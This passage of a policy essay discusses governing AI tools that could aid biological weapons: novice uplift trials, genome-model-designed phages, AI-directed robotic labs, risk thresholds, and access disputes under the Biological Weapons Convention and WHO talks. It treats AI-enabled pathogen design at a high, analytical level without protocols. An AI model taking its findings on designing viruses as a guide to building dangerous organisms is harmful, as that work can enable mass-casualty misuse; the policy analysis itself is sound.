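The models have changed a lot since then. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic has since moved from Opus 4 to Opus 5.5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.2. The trial provides a baseline for later trials, but it is not an estimate of what a novice could do with AI in December 2026.

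Neither experiment was designed to measure uplift for experts or the benefit of a specialised biological tool. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial calls for researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift now, because these will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the research is new.

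### Sixteen working viruses

The clearest evidence about biological AI tools comes from work with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the Evo DNA model to write complete phage genomes. They started from a small, well-studied phage, trained the models further on related viruses and used software to discard designs that looked unlikely to work. They selected 302 of the thousands of designs and built 285, of which 16 (5.6%) produced working viruses.

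The 16 new phages were still close to nature, with genomes 93.2% to 98.8% similar to those of their nearest natural relatives. Designs closer to a natural genome were more likely to work. Nine of the 16 worked with the exact sequences the models generated, while the other seven picked up changes during construction or growth. Simon Jackson, a phage researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, thinks natural evolution helped refine some of the designs.

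Even so, the models did far better than chance. Among the designs with no more than 25 protein-altering changes, three out of five worked. King and colleagues estimated from earlier research on the template virus that only about 2% of genomes with that many random changes would survive. A mixture of the generated phages also overcame resistance in two strains of bacteria that a comparable mixture of natural phages couldn't infect, which could eventually help doctors treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

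This shows that a skilled team with a good laboratory can get working viruses from a genome-writing model, but not that the team could do the same for a virus that infects people. The template has only 11 genes, and scientists have studied it for decades and can test new versions quickly and safely. Evo 2's developers had also left viruses that infect humans out of its original training data.

Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, considers the risk lower than that from chatbots, because someone has to test the designs one by one and most fail. This is reassuring about amateurs, but less so about a state programme or other well-funded group, which might be able to afford several hundred failures.

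#### Whether the phages crossed a threshold

The phage study also shows that an if-then rule can be hard to apply. In 2025 the National Academies committee concluded that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch. One of its suggested triggers for a risk assessment was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus".

King and colleagues' phages replicate, and at least one is different enough from known phages to count as a new species under some definitions. But the team relied on a natural template, and 269 of the 285 genomes failed, so it is hard to say the model worked "predictably". Officials could reasonably disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. This ambiguity matters little if crossing the threshold leads to an assessment, since an unnecessary one wastes only some time, but it would matter much more if it led to a ban.

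The 2024 criteria for pre-release testing would probably have missed these models. Training Evo 2 took about a fiftieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Bloomfield and colleagues gave as an example threshold, and developers did not need secret pathogen data to train the Evo models. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to revise the criteria as technology changed, and this case suggests they should. A threshold based on what a model can do would be better than one based on its size, but regulators would have to test many more models, at least quickly, to apply it.

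### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

In OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 directed robots in search of a cheaper recipe for making proteins. This work bears on a different obstacle, the need for manual laboratory skill. The recipe cut costs by 40%, but human researchers with the same robots might also have found a cheaper one, so that figure doesn't measure uplift.

The task suited automation because the robots could try many recipes and each trial gave the model a number to improve. Building a dangerous organism would involve more varied steps, slower feedback and failures that are harder to diagnose. An attacker would also have to own an automated laboratory or deceive the company that ran it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a lone attacker could do today.

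It is stronger evidence that the results of the novice trial may not last. Many participants in that trial failed at physical work, and robots can increasingly do some of that work. The National Academies committee expected that better automated laboratories might make designs easier to build and test. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) already describes biological tools as parts of increasingly automated workflows. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may be better at directing such a laboratory.

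In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues suggested a proxy test that would record how many steps an AI system can complete without help. They didn't say what percentage of steps should count as dangerous. Choosing that figure before a system reaches it would be easier than negotiating it afterwards with a company that wants to sell the system.

### Rating the tools that already exist

Nobody could run an eight-week trial for every biological AI tool. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe tried a faster approach in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025. They identified more than 1,000 tools and rated several dozen of the most advanced by their potential for misuse. They grouped the tools into types, such as those that design proteins or predict the properties of pathogens, and considered how someone might misuse each type.

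Supporters of an if-then rule can point out that 44 of the 57 tools studied did not get a high rating, even though they were among the most advanced. A rule that restricted all biological AI tools would therefore mostly burden users of tools that cause less concern.

The Index is less helpful to anyone who wants proof of danger before restricting a tool. Most of the high-rated tools were already fully open, so a new restriction would come too late. The ratings are also judgements about what a tool could contribute to misuse, whereas an uplift experiment measures what people achieve with it. A high rating is a good reason to test a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool has made an attack easier.

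Ratings also become outdated. The Index appeared 11 months before King and colleagues published their phages in *Science*. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a follow-on project to the Index. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation on the Index, Zakaria (2026) called for structured monitoring and simultaneous work on safeguards. That goes further than a strict if-then rule, which would require safeguards only after a dangerous result.

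### What thresholds are good for

Without agreed thresholds, people can interpret almost any result as support for what they already believe. A cautious official might see the 16 phages as proof of danger, while an enthusiast might see the 269 failures as proof of safety. Writing the thresholds down in advance makes it harder for either of them to change the standard later.

Most experts and forecasters had expected AI to help novices considerably more than it did in the laboratory trial. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the results. If governments had restricted chatbots in early 2025 solely because the models outscored virologists on written tests, they would have relied on a measure that turned out to be a poor guide to novices' success in the laboratory.

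Thresholds also constrain people who want fewer restrictions. A developer who agrees beforehand that a certain test result would justify API-only access can't easily dismiss that result later. But setting a threshold requires knowing which level of capability would matter. About 25 experts discussed risk thresholds at a workshop in Paris in 2025. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes the workshop, acknowledges that scientists and policymakers don't fully understand how capable the leading models are or how much biological harm they might enable.

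### Tests that arrive after the model

The most practical objection is that good tests are slow. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

METR's post proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict real-world performance well. Companies would keep using the quicker tests for each new model. Finding experienced staff is harder than finding the money, since the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used set of written biology tests. This schedule would be easier to defend if progress were steady rather than sudden, and NTI's spring 2026 survey of the field found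 steady, incremental progress in biological AI tools.

The proposal requires that the developer be able to reverse the release. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. Nobody can do this once the weights are published. Before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, a developer would therefore need to finish the demanding tests and account for improvements that others might make later.

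### Abilities that appear after release

A model can pass every test and become dangerous later. The developers of the first Evo model left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data and then published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those scientists used a harmless family of viruses, but the developers could not have stopped someone from using a dangerous one.

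The phage work shows the same problem with harmless viruses. Twelve of the 16 working phages came from Evo 1, whose weights had been public since 2024. In King and colleagues' tests, the original models could not reproduce the template virus but versions with further training could, so an evaluator who tested only the originals would have missed this ability.

Evaluators can address this by doing the extra training themselves. They would give the model relevant data, connect it to other software, and test the improved version before the developer published anything. Testing would be slower and more expensive, and it would still miss techniques and data that didn't exist yet, but it would give a much better idea of what a capable user could do with the weights. For hosted models, evaluators can repeat the tests as new methods appear.

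### Tests that nobody should run

No responsible laboratory would build a new human pathogen to find out whether an AI design works, so evaluators have to rely on proxies. The phage study is in effect a good one, because it safely measures whether a model can write a functioning viral genome. It is hard to know how far the result applies, though, because a model might succeed with an 11-gene phage but fail with a larger virus, or fail with phages but do better with viruses for which it has more data.

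Evaluators could get better evidence by combining several proxies, such as computer predictions, experiments with harmless viruses and trials of how well people follow a model's advice, and by taking a consistent pattern more seriously than a single result. The National Academies committee also suggested evaluating tools in an isolated "sandbox" environment. These methods would not remove the uncertainty about the most dangerous uses, so any threshold would have to include a margin for it.

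### Who has to prove what

Much of the disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under the strictest if-then rule, access stays open unless a test shows danger. Zhang and colleagues instead want governments and developers either to show that a widely available model doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or to add much stronger safeguards first.

These two rules would lead to different decisions after the laboratory trial. The trial found no significant increase in completion of the central tasks, so the strict if-then rule would leave access open. But it could not rule out an improvement of up to about 2.6 times on a typical task, so a regulator who wanted proof of safety might restrict access. If a rule ignores the size of the trial, a developer could benefit from running a weak test, because a small trial is less likely to detect an increase.

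A better threshold would be based on the range of plausible effects. For example, a government could let a tool stay open only if tests show that it is unlikely to triple novices' success. The mid-2025 chatbots would have narrowly met that condition for a typical laboratory task. If the trial had been smaller or less careful, the range would have been wider and the chatbots would have failed. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for good tests. A government could also set a stricter limit for tools that might contribute to a pandemic.

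Safeguards also take months to build, so waiting for a bad result before starting would leave a dangerous gap. METR's post recommends that companies develop them early and decide which results would require their use. This approach keeps most of the if-then argument, since researchers retain their access in the meantime, but developers could not treat the absence of proof as a reason to do nothing.

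The 2024 and 2025 proposals both concentrate on test results that would lead to more scrutiny, but a phased regime also needs to specify which results would lead to less. If a government restricts a tool because it helped people in a proxy test, the developer should know whether better safeguards, a repeat of the test or a new defence against the threat would be enough to reopen access.

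## The case for access as an entitlement of all countries

Vetting, data controls, screening and if-then rules are all based on the harm a tool could do, whereas many developing countries start from a right to access. They argue that peaceful biology is owed to everyone, that they gave up biological weapons partly in return for it, and that security checks can become trade barriers. On this view, anyone who refuses a laboratory in Accra access to a protein-design tool has to justify the refusal, and the laboratory doesn't have to earn access.

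### What Article X promises

The legal basis for this view is Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. It gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and obliges them to facilitate that exchange. Members must also, where they can, help others develop and apply biology, for example to prevent disease. The article's second paragraph requires members to carry out the convention in a way designed to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development.

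*BWC Article X* (Shearer et al., 2025) traces the wording of Article X to a 1971 proposal by Soviet-aligned states, which borrowed heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-aligned countries then pressed for the duty to cooperate. Few governments objected, and the article gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join the convention.

Model weights and code fit fairly naturally under "scientific and technological information". But the article binds governments, and companies own many of the strongest models. A government that lets a company choose its own customers probably hasn't breached the article. A government that blocks foreign users itself, as happened for a time under export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5, is harder to defend unless it has a good security reason.

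### The long dispute over export denials

Exporting countries enforce Article III, the ban on helping weapons programmes, partly by refusing export licences. Importing countries have complained for decades that these refusals also stop legitimate trade. They direct much of their anger at the Australia Group, which wrote its export lists without many other countries taking part.

In the 1990s, when members were negotiating a verification protocol, China and others proposed ending all restrictions on transfers between members. Other proposals would have brought export controls inside the convention and created a body to rule on refused transfers. All of these proposals failed when the talks collapsed in 2001. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have since led the complaints, mainly about American sanctions, which they say keep out medical and biological supplies. The accused governments reply that they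 give a great deal of assistance and don't block legitimate transfers.

The dispute came up again in Geneva in August 2026, at talks on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the meeting, describes transfer controls as one of the most difficult issues over the years. The chair asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands to look for new wording on them. India and Norway led separate talks on "unilateral coercive measures", essentially sanctions, and reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone".

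On the last day, delegates agreed a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers, but only after rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. They accepted one of its sub-paragraphs and left another open. The accepted text is provisional, because it binds no member if the full report is not adopted. Returning to the earlier wording let both sides keep their positions, so it did little to settle which countries may refuse which transfers.

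In a related argument about funding, India pointed out that contributions to a proposed fund for cooperation had at first been compulsory for members but had become voluntary during the search for consensus. A country that regards assistance as a right has reason to dislike a fund that depends on donors' generosity.

### How governments read the article

Shearer and colleagues interviewed 48 experts from 26 countries between June 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-nine of the experts worked on or with national delegations, nine came from international organisations and ten were independent. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks to anyone, sorted the transcripts by theme and compared what different groups had said.

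The interviewees disagreed most about what the article is for. Many from developing and non-aligned countries saw development as a core part of the treaty. One described a "grand bargain" in which countries renounce biological weapons in exchange for access to biological tools. Interviewees from richer countries more often saw the treaty as a disarmament agreement, under which assistance should focus on deliberate threats. There is no agreed measure of compliance, so donors can accurately cite the help they have given while recipients accurately cite what they still lack.

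Interviewees disagreed much less about export controls, which those from every region and income group broadly supported. Several, including some from non-aligned countries, said that controls make cooperation easier by reassuring the exporter. The main complaint was secrecy, because a country that doesn't know why an exporter refused it can't contest the decision or fix the problem.

Sanctions can also block trade that they formally allow. Suppliers may not want the trouble of applying for an exemption, and official figures on refusals leave out the applications that were never made. Statistics on AI access would have the same gap, since a company that doesn't offer its model in a country has no refusals there to count.

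The convention's system for matching requests for assistance with offers works badly. Its database held 76 requests and 30 offers, and none of the interviewees could name a partnership that had come from it. The requests tended to be for equipment, technology and capacity building, while more of the offers concerned preventing proliferation and implementing the treaty.

Thirteen delegations declined to take part, and Shearer and colleagues don't present the sample as representative. The interviews were about biology in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, if most critics of export controls accept them in principle and object to unexplained refusals, there is more room for compromise than the speeches in Geneva suggest.

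### The same bargain over pathogens

Governments are negotiating a similar exchange at the World Health Organization. During the pandemic, scientists in Botswana shared sequences of the Omicron variant while people in poorer countries were still waiting for vaccines. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is meant to prevent a repeat through a system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would get a fair share of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. The agreement puts the two duties "on an equal footing", but it can't take effect until governments finish the annex that will set out the details.

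A bloc of roughly 100 low- and middle-income countries wants guaranteed benefits in return for rapid sharing, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026). Richer countries put more weight on protecting pharmaceutical innovation and on open access to sequences. The two sides turned these positions into rival designs in July 2026, and Buder (2026) compares them in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*.

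| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data stay | With the country or a regional centre | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| How users get access | They register and accept terms, and analyse the data where they are held | By different routes, with some room for open access |
| When manufacturers take on duties | Before they get access | At a point that depends on the user and on whether there is an emergency |
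| Main objection | It could slow research and drive users to other sources | Some users could take the data and owe nothing |

Under the African model, a manufacturer would sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of the products it develops and supply another 10% at cost (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks*). In response to fears of delay, the Africa Group cites a European genomic network that it says works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. This reasonably addresses the concern for a scientist with a question about a new variant, but training a large AI model on data held in dozens of places would be much harder.

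By September, almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the talks wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. The EU opposes them, and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). One delegate told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that developing countries would not accept a duty to share pathogens while richer countries resisted contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

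The latest round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The negotiators reported significant progress on both access and benefits, and they plan three more rounds from January to March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They hope to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. They had not finished by the May 2026 assembly, which gave them another year.

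### Why countries that share data will ask for the tools

Many countries supply the sequences that biological AI tools learn from. *Overlooked Potential Users of the PABS System and Implications for Benefit-Sharing* (Rao and Shashikant, 2025), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists AI platforms and DNA suppliers among the "major free-riders" on pathogen data. One of its examples is BenevolentAI, whose software helped identify an existing arthritis drug as a treatment for COVID-19. Rao and Shashikant want such companies to have the same duties as other users of the PABS system. A government that accepts this argument could reasonably ask for access to the AI models as well as to the medicines they help identify.

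Proving what any one country is owed would be difficult. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a model blends millions of sequences into shared parameters, so nobody can show that a particular sequence led to a particular drug. Love would instead require every manufacturer to have an agreement with WHO before selling pandemic products, wherever its data came from. That works for vaccines because regulators have to approve them, but a developer can publish a protein-design model or sell access to it without anyone's approval. A claim on the tools themselves would therefore need another means of enforcement, such as conditions on research funding or on the use of shared data.

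Voluntary payments have started poorly. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, large companies that profit from genetic sequence data, including AI companies, should contribute to the Cali Fund. The suggested rate is 0.1% of revenue or 1% of profit, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Cali Fund launched company contributions welcome* (2025). Eco-Business' *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* reported that the first donation was $1,000. One early payment doesn't show how much the fund will raise, but it helps explain why developing countries want contracts.

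Supporters of benefit-sharing and of biosecurity both want to know who downloads data. Rao and Shashikant object to databases that allow anonymous downloads, because nobody can collect benefits from an unknown user. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the proposal for data levels, doesn't want sensitive pathogen data online "where no one can track who downloads it" (quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists*, 2026). A single registration system could serve both purposes, but it would serve neither if the countries that supplied the data had to pass stricter checks than the companies that used them.

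### India's proposals

India has tried to combine the development and security arguments. At a conference in New Delhi in December 2025, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, promoted a National Implementation Framework for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Asianet Newsable, the framework would have each country identify the most dangerous agents, oversee dual-use research, set up domestic reporting, manage incidents and keep training its people. Governments would do most of this at home, so the framework avoids the argument over who may refuse exports. It could also help a country show foreign suppliers that it is a safe destination. Rules on AI tools would fit most naturally under the oversight of dual-use research.

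A November 2026 commentary in Hindustan Times goes further, proposing that India offer DNA screening as an inexpensive public service, much as it built national systems for digital identity and payments. The proposal isn't government policy. Small suppliers "from Pune to Nairobi" would get help running open-source screening software, and a separate body would test whether it worked. Suppliers would also get published review times and a way to appeal wrongly delayed orders.

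The commentary proposes that India make three requests at the convention's 2027 review conference: a common minimum standard, help for developing countries to meet it, and mutual recognition of trusted assessments. Mutual recognition bears most directly on trade. Under the new American purchasing rules, an Indian DNA company could screen every order carefully and still lose federally funded customers because it lacked US certification. Mutual recognition would let it pass one inspection for several markets. But the US government would have to trust the Indian inspectors, and the commentary acknowledges that an assurance service is worth little unless foreign buyers and regulators accept it.

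### The right to refuse

Exporting governments reply that Article X covers only peaceful purposes, and that Articles III and IV oblige them to prevent misuse. They see refusing a transfer as a sovereign decision and sometimes a duty. Some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees argued that an international body with power over refused transfers would infringe national sovereignty, and that decisions by consensus could weaken protection. A state suspected of having a weapons programme could sit on such a body and help decide whether others had to supply it.

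The case for caution is stronger for AI tools than for most equipment. An exporter can stop supplying parts for a fermenter, but it can't take back published weights. Users may also hide where they are. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people concealed their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Such cases give a host good reason to want to know where its users are. They are a weaker argument for excluding whole countries, because a determined user can fake a location while an honest scientist in an excluded country gets no access.

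The host could also have a duty to explain its refusals without losing its right to refuse. It could tell applicants which requirement they had failed without revealing intelligence or how it detects fraud. They could then train their staff or improve their security and try again. If the host gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it refused on security, commercial or political grounds.

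### Whether hosted access would be enough

Suppose a public health institute in Kampala wants to use a high-risk protein-design tool. The tool's host offers API access at a low price, trains the institute's staff and lets a panel of African scientists review applications from the region. This would meet much of the claim under Article X. The institute could do the research without buying expensive computers, and reviewers who knew the local institutions would be less likely to treat an applicant as suspicious because its name was unfamiliar.

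The panel's powers would be contentious, because exporting countries have resisted giving any outside body the final word on transfers, and AI companies would probably resist too. But a panel that could only advise might seem to have no real influence. A workable compromise would let the panel approve ordinary applications, while the host kept a veto that it had to explain in writing.

The institute would still depend on the host. Many developing countries want their own biotechnology partly so that they rely less on help from richer ones. A presentation published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes a warning that a cloud customer without a practical way to leave has "effectively ceded strategic autonomy to the provider". The same applies here. If a foreign government ordered the host to cut off Uganda during an outbreak, training and local reviewers would help little.

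African governments have already taken a position on this kind of dependence over their own data. Under their proposal for pathogen sequences, "custody is never surrendered" and "access is granted, the resource is not." AI companies treat their model weights in much the same way, and for a similar reason, because whoever holds the resource sets the terms. Governments that insist on custody of their sequences are unlikely to regard API access as equal to holding a model. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers also has little ground to object when a country does the same with its data.

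For most tools, this conflict needn't arise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework would let legitimate users have the weights of lower-risk models, and many of the leading tools are already open. Laboratories in poorer countries often lack the computing power and trained staff to use them, and a donor can provide both without handing over anything dangerous.

Access is hardest to decide for the few tools whose weights could do serious harm. Withholding those weights from everyone is easier to defend than sharing them only with allies. Withholding them would also fit India's request in the August talks that any verification arrangements apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all members. Special access for British and American institutions makes this policy harder to defend, even though they don't receive the weights either.

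A host could offer stronger guarantees by running the model on servers in several regions, as CEPI plans to do with its network of computing centres, and by signing a contract to continue service during an outbreak. But each guarantee would weaken security. Copies in more places give thieves more targets, and a government that controls the building could seize the weights. Guarantees that make it harder for a host to cut off a country unfairly also make it harder to cut off one that is misusing the tool.

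The pandemic talks suggest that governments want both a dependable supply and the means to produce their own. They mainly want contracts that guarantee them a share of vaccines, and Indonesia told the November round that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Guaranteed API access would be the closest equivalent for AI. But Rao and Shashikant also discuss licences that would let other manufacturers make the products, and the AI equivalent of those licences is access to the model weights. A binding contract for hosted access could therefore satisfy a country that mainly wants reliable tools in an emergency, but probably not one that wants to build its own industry.

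## Which body could set an international standard

Countries that want secure tools and countries that want guaranteed access would both benefit from common rules on which tools need checks, how to test them and what users must show. No existing body has the members, expertise and legal power to write and enforce all of those rules. The Biological Weapons Convention has the strongest claim to the role, because nearly every country belongs to it and it already bans the worst harm that an access standard would help prevent. But its members act slowly and still don't know whether four years of talks on strengthening it will succeed.

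### A scientific advisory body for the convention

The convention has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025), but no scientific advisers of its own. In 2022 the members set up a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, including a permanent mechanism for following developments in science. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out a design for this mechanism, and delegates have since revised parts of the design.

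Every member could name one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the topics assigned to it. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, serving as individuals rather than government representatives, would meet for six days a year and turn that review into findings and recommendations. The members could also create temporary groups of up to 15 people, including outside specialists, to study narrow technical questions. One group might study which tests a genome-writing model should pass before its developer publishes the weights.

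The draft gives the mechanism no decision-making authority, so it could only advise. Members would choose its broad themes by consensus at their five-yearly Review Conferences. The International Science Council (2025) had recommended a dedicated body that gives continuous advice, which would be hard for a mechanism that meets ten days a year. Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on one of its models within about two months of launch, so a committee on this schedule could describe trends in AI but couldn't keep a list of risky tools up to date.

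Its reports could still be valuable, because a government that distrusts American companies might accept a finding from a committee that included its own scientists. The committee resembles the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also has 25 members serving in a personal capacity. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026) reports that speakers with experience of such bodies thought recording dissenting views in a final report was legitimate and often more useful than hiding them.

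### What the consensus rule does

The Working Group takes decisions by consensus, so a single member can block its report. Delegates disagree about whether the new scientific bodies should do the same. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that some delegates at the February 2026 session wanted the experts to report by consensus, though many of these delegates would accept a report that set out the different views. This matters for AI because a result such as the 16 working phages can support different conclusions. A report explaining the disagreement would help governments, but if the experts had to agree on a single conclusion, one of them could block any warning.

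Deciding by consensus also encourages delegations to make their approval of one paragraph conditional on another. In the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript from August 2026, Russia repeatedly declined to approve text on the science mechanism until others approved a paragraph elsewhere in the report. Delegates also argued about whether the mechanism should report every year or only to the Review Conferences. Britain objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the value of the advice. According to CBW Events, delegates settled later that week on annual reports to the members and a five-year compilation for each Review Conference.

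### The draft report after August 2026

By the end of the December 2025 session, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events. By the end of the August session, they had agreed on 93.5% of it, either formally or in informal talks. The chair, Brazil's Frederico Meyer, compared the work to climbing the Himalaya, where "the problem is the last steps", according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

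| Subject | Position at the end of the August session |
|---|---|
| Science mechanism | Delegates agreed the reporting schedule, the temporary groups and how to replace committee members who leave, but not how to ensure a balance of regions and sexes |
| Verification | They agreed almost all of the list of subjects for a future working group |
| Yearly declarations about laboratories | They agreed the whole section |
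| Fund for cooperation | They hadn't agreed who may donate or what role donors should have |
| Consensus in the new bodies | The chair set this aside |
| Powers of the annual meeting of members | The chair set this aside |
| Sanctions and transfer controls | The chair set this aside, and smaller talks then produced partial agreement |

The members are further from agreement than the percentage suggests, because the remaining text includes several of the oldest disputes and the agreed text is still provisional. The powers of the annual meeting are especially relevant to AI because, if only a Review Conference could give the scientists a new topic, a tool that appeared just after one conference might go five years without an official assessment.

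Staffing is another problem. To save time, the chair divided the hardest subjects among small groups that met at the same time, but some delegations had only one person available. Even Australia asked for more time to consider a text because it couldn't be in every room. Small delegations would also struggle to negotiate a detailed standard for AI models. The convention's support unit has four full-time staff, and the October 2025 draft would add only three to help run the new mechanisms.

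### The quarrel over the Tianjin guidelines

The October 2025 draft would have had members "welcome" the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines as one useful model for voluntary use. In August the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them, which Russia opposed. Iran suggested that members merely "take note" of the guidelines. China pointed out that earlier text had used the word "endorse" and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

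None of these verbs would have bound anyone, and an American university helped write the guidelines, so the dispute is probably more about China's standing than the conduct of scientists. It suggests that a future access standard would be more likely to win agreement if it were not identified with one country. It also suggests that members who can't agree how to word a statement about a voluntary code are far from agreeing on binding rules for model weights.

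### December 2026 and the Review Conference

The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, so it had no outcome as of 5 December. The Convention's members hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December and are due to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference there. The chair wants that conference to put some measures into effect immediately. Otherwise, those measures might have to wait for the following conference, in 2032.

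Italy's Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference that created the Working Group, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to discuss using another forum. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could be the basis for scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members wouldn't have to balance security measures against promises of cooperation. That would simplify negotiation but remove the main thing many developing countries want from the current talks.

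### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman immediately endorsed the idea. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details, of which there were few. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* found no official text of the speech on the websites of the White House, the State Department or the US mission to the UN, and cautioned that other parts of the government may not have agreed to some of the remarks.

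The proposal was to use AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, not to regulate AI tools. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system can't create a verification regime that members haven't agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret information. For example, software might compare a country's declared laboratories with its scientific publications, but it would have little to compare for the many members that submit no declarations.

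The idea seems to have had little effect on the talks in Geneva. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting future work on verification to the ban in Article I and the duty in Article II to destroy existing weapons. In August it raised questions about the words "legally-binding". CBW Events' daily account of the August session doesn't mention an AI verification system. The Working Group plans a successor group to study verification, including how new technology might help, so the idea could return there. But the new group would normally report to the 2032 conference.

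American leadership on an access standard looks even less likely. In his September 2026 speech to the UN, Trump rejected international regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. The White House has also gone from about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration to a small group that includes a part-time RAND employee, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report.

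### Guidance from the WHO

The World Health Organization can publish guidance without every government approving each sentence. Its 2022 framework on responsible life sciences is broad enough to cover AI tools, but it leaves institutions to decide how to apply it to them. WHO has since turned the framework into a self-assessment, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool. As UNIDIR describes it, a government or institution works through the tool step by step and receives a risk score and a list of priorities. WHO could add questions about AI, such as whether a university reviews a biological model before publishing its weights and who can stop publication.

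A self-assessment costs little and doesn't require a country to admit inspectors, so it is practical for governments that are only starting to write rules. WHO also works with health ministries around the world and has regional offices that know local laboratories. But nobody has to act on the score, and a careless institution can rate itself highly. WHO's expertise is in health and laboratories, so it would need outside help to specify tests for AI models. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, also completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026.

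WHO would find it much harder to make the rules binding. It can adopt binding regulations on only a few subjects, such as quarantine and the safety of medicines in international trade, and AI models don't fit easily under any of them. A treaty would take years. The pathogen-sharing annex to the Pandemic Agreement is still unfinished after nine rounds of talks, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

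### Technical standards through ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) passes a draft standard if two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The national standards bodies of the United States, China, Russia and India all belong to ISO, and no single one of them could veto a standard on biological AI tools. ISO already has standards for managing AI systems and for managing biological risk in laboratories, which a new standard could build on.

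An ISO standard could define terms and specify what a test report must contain and how a host should check users and handle complaints. A laboratory in Nairobi and a company in Boston could then show a customer or regulator the same kind of certificate. Independent certifiers can audit organisations against ISO standards, though ISO does no inspections itself.

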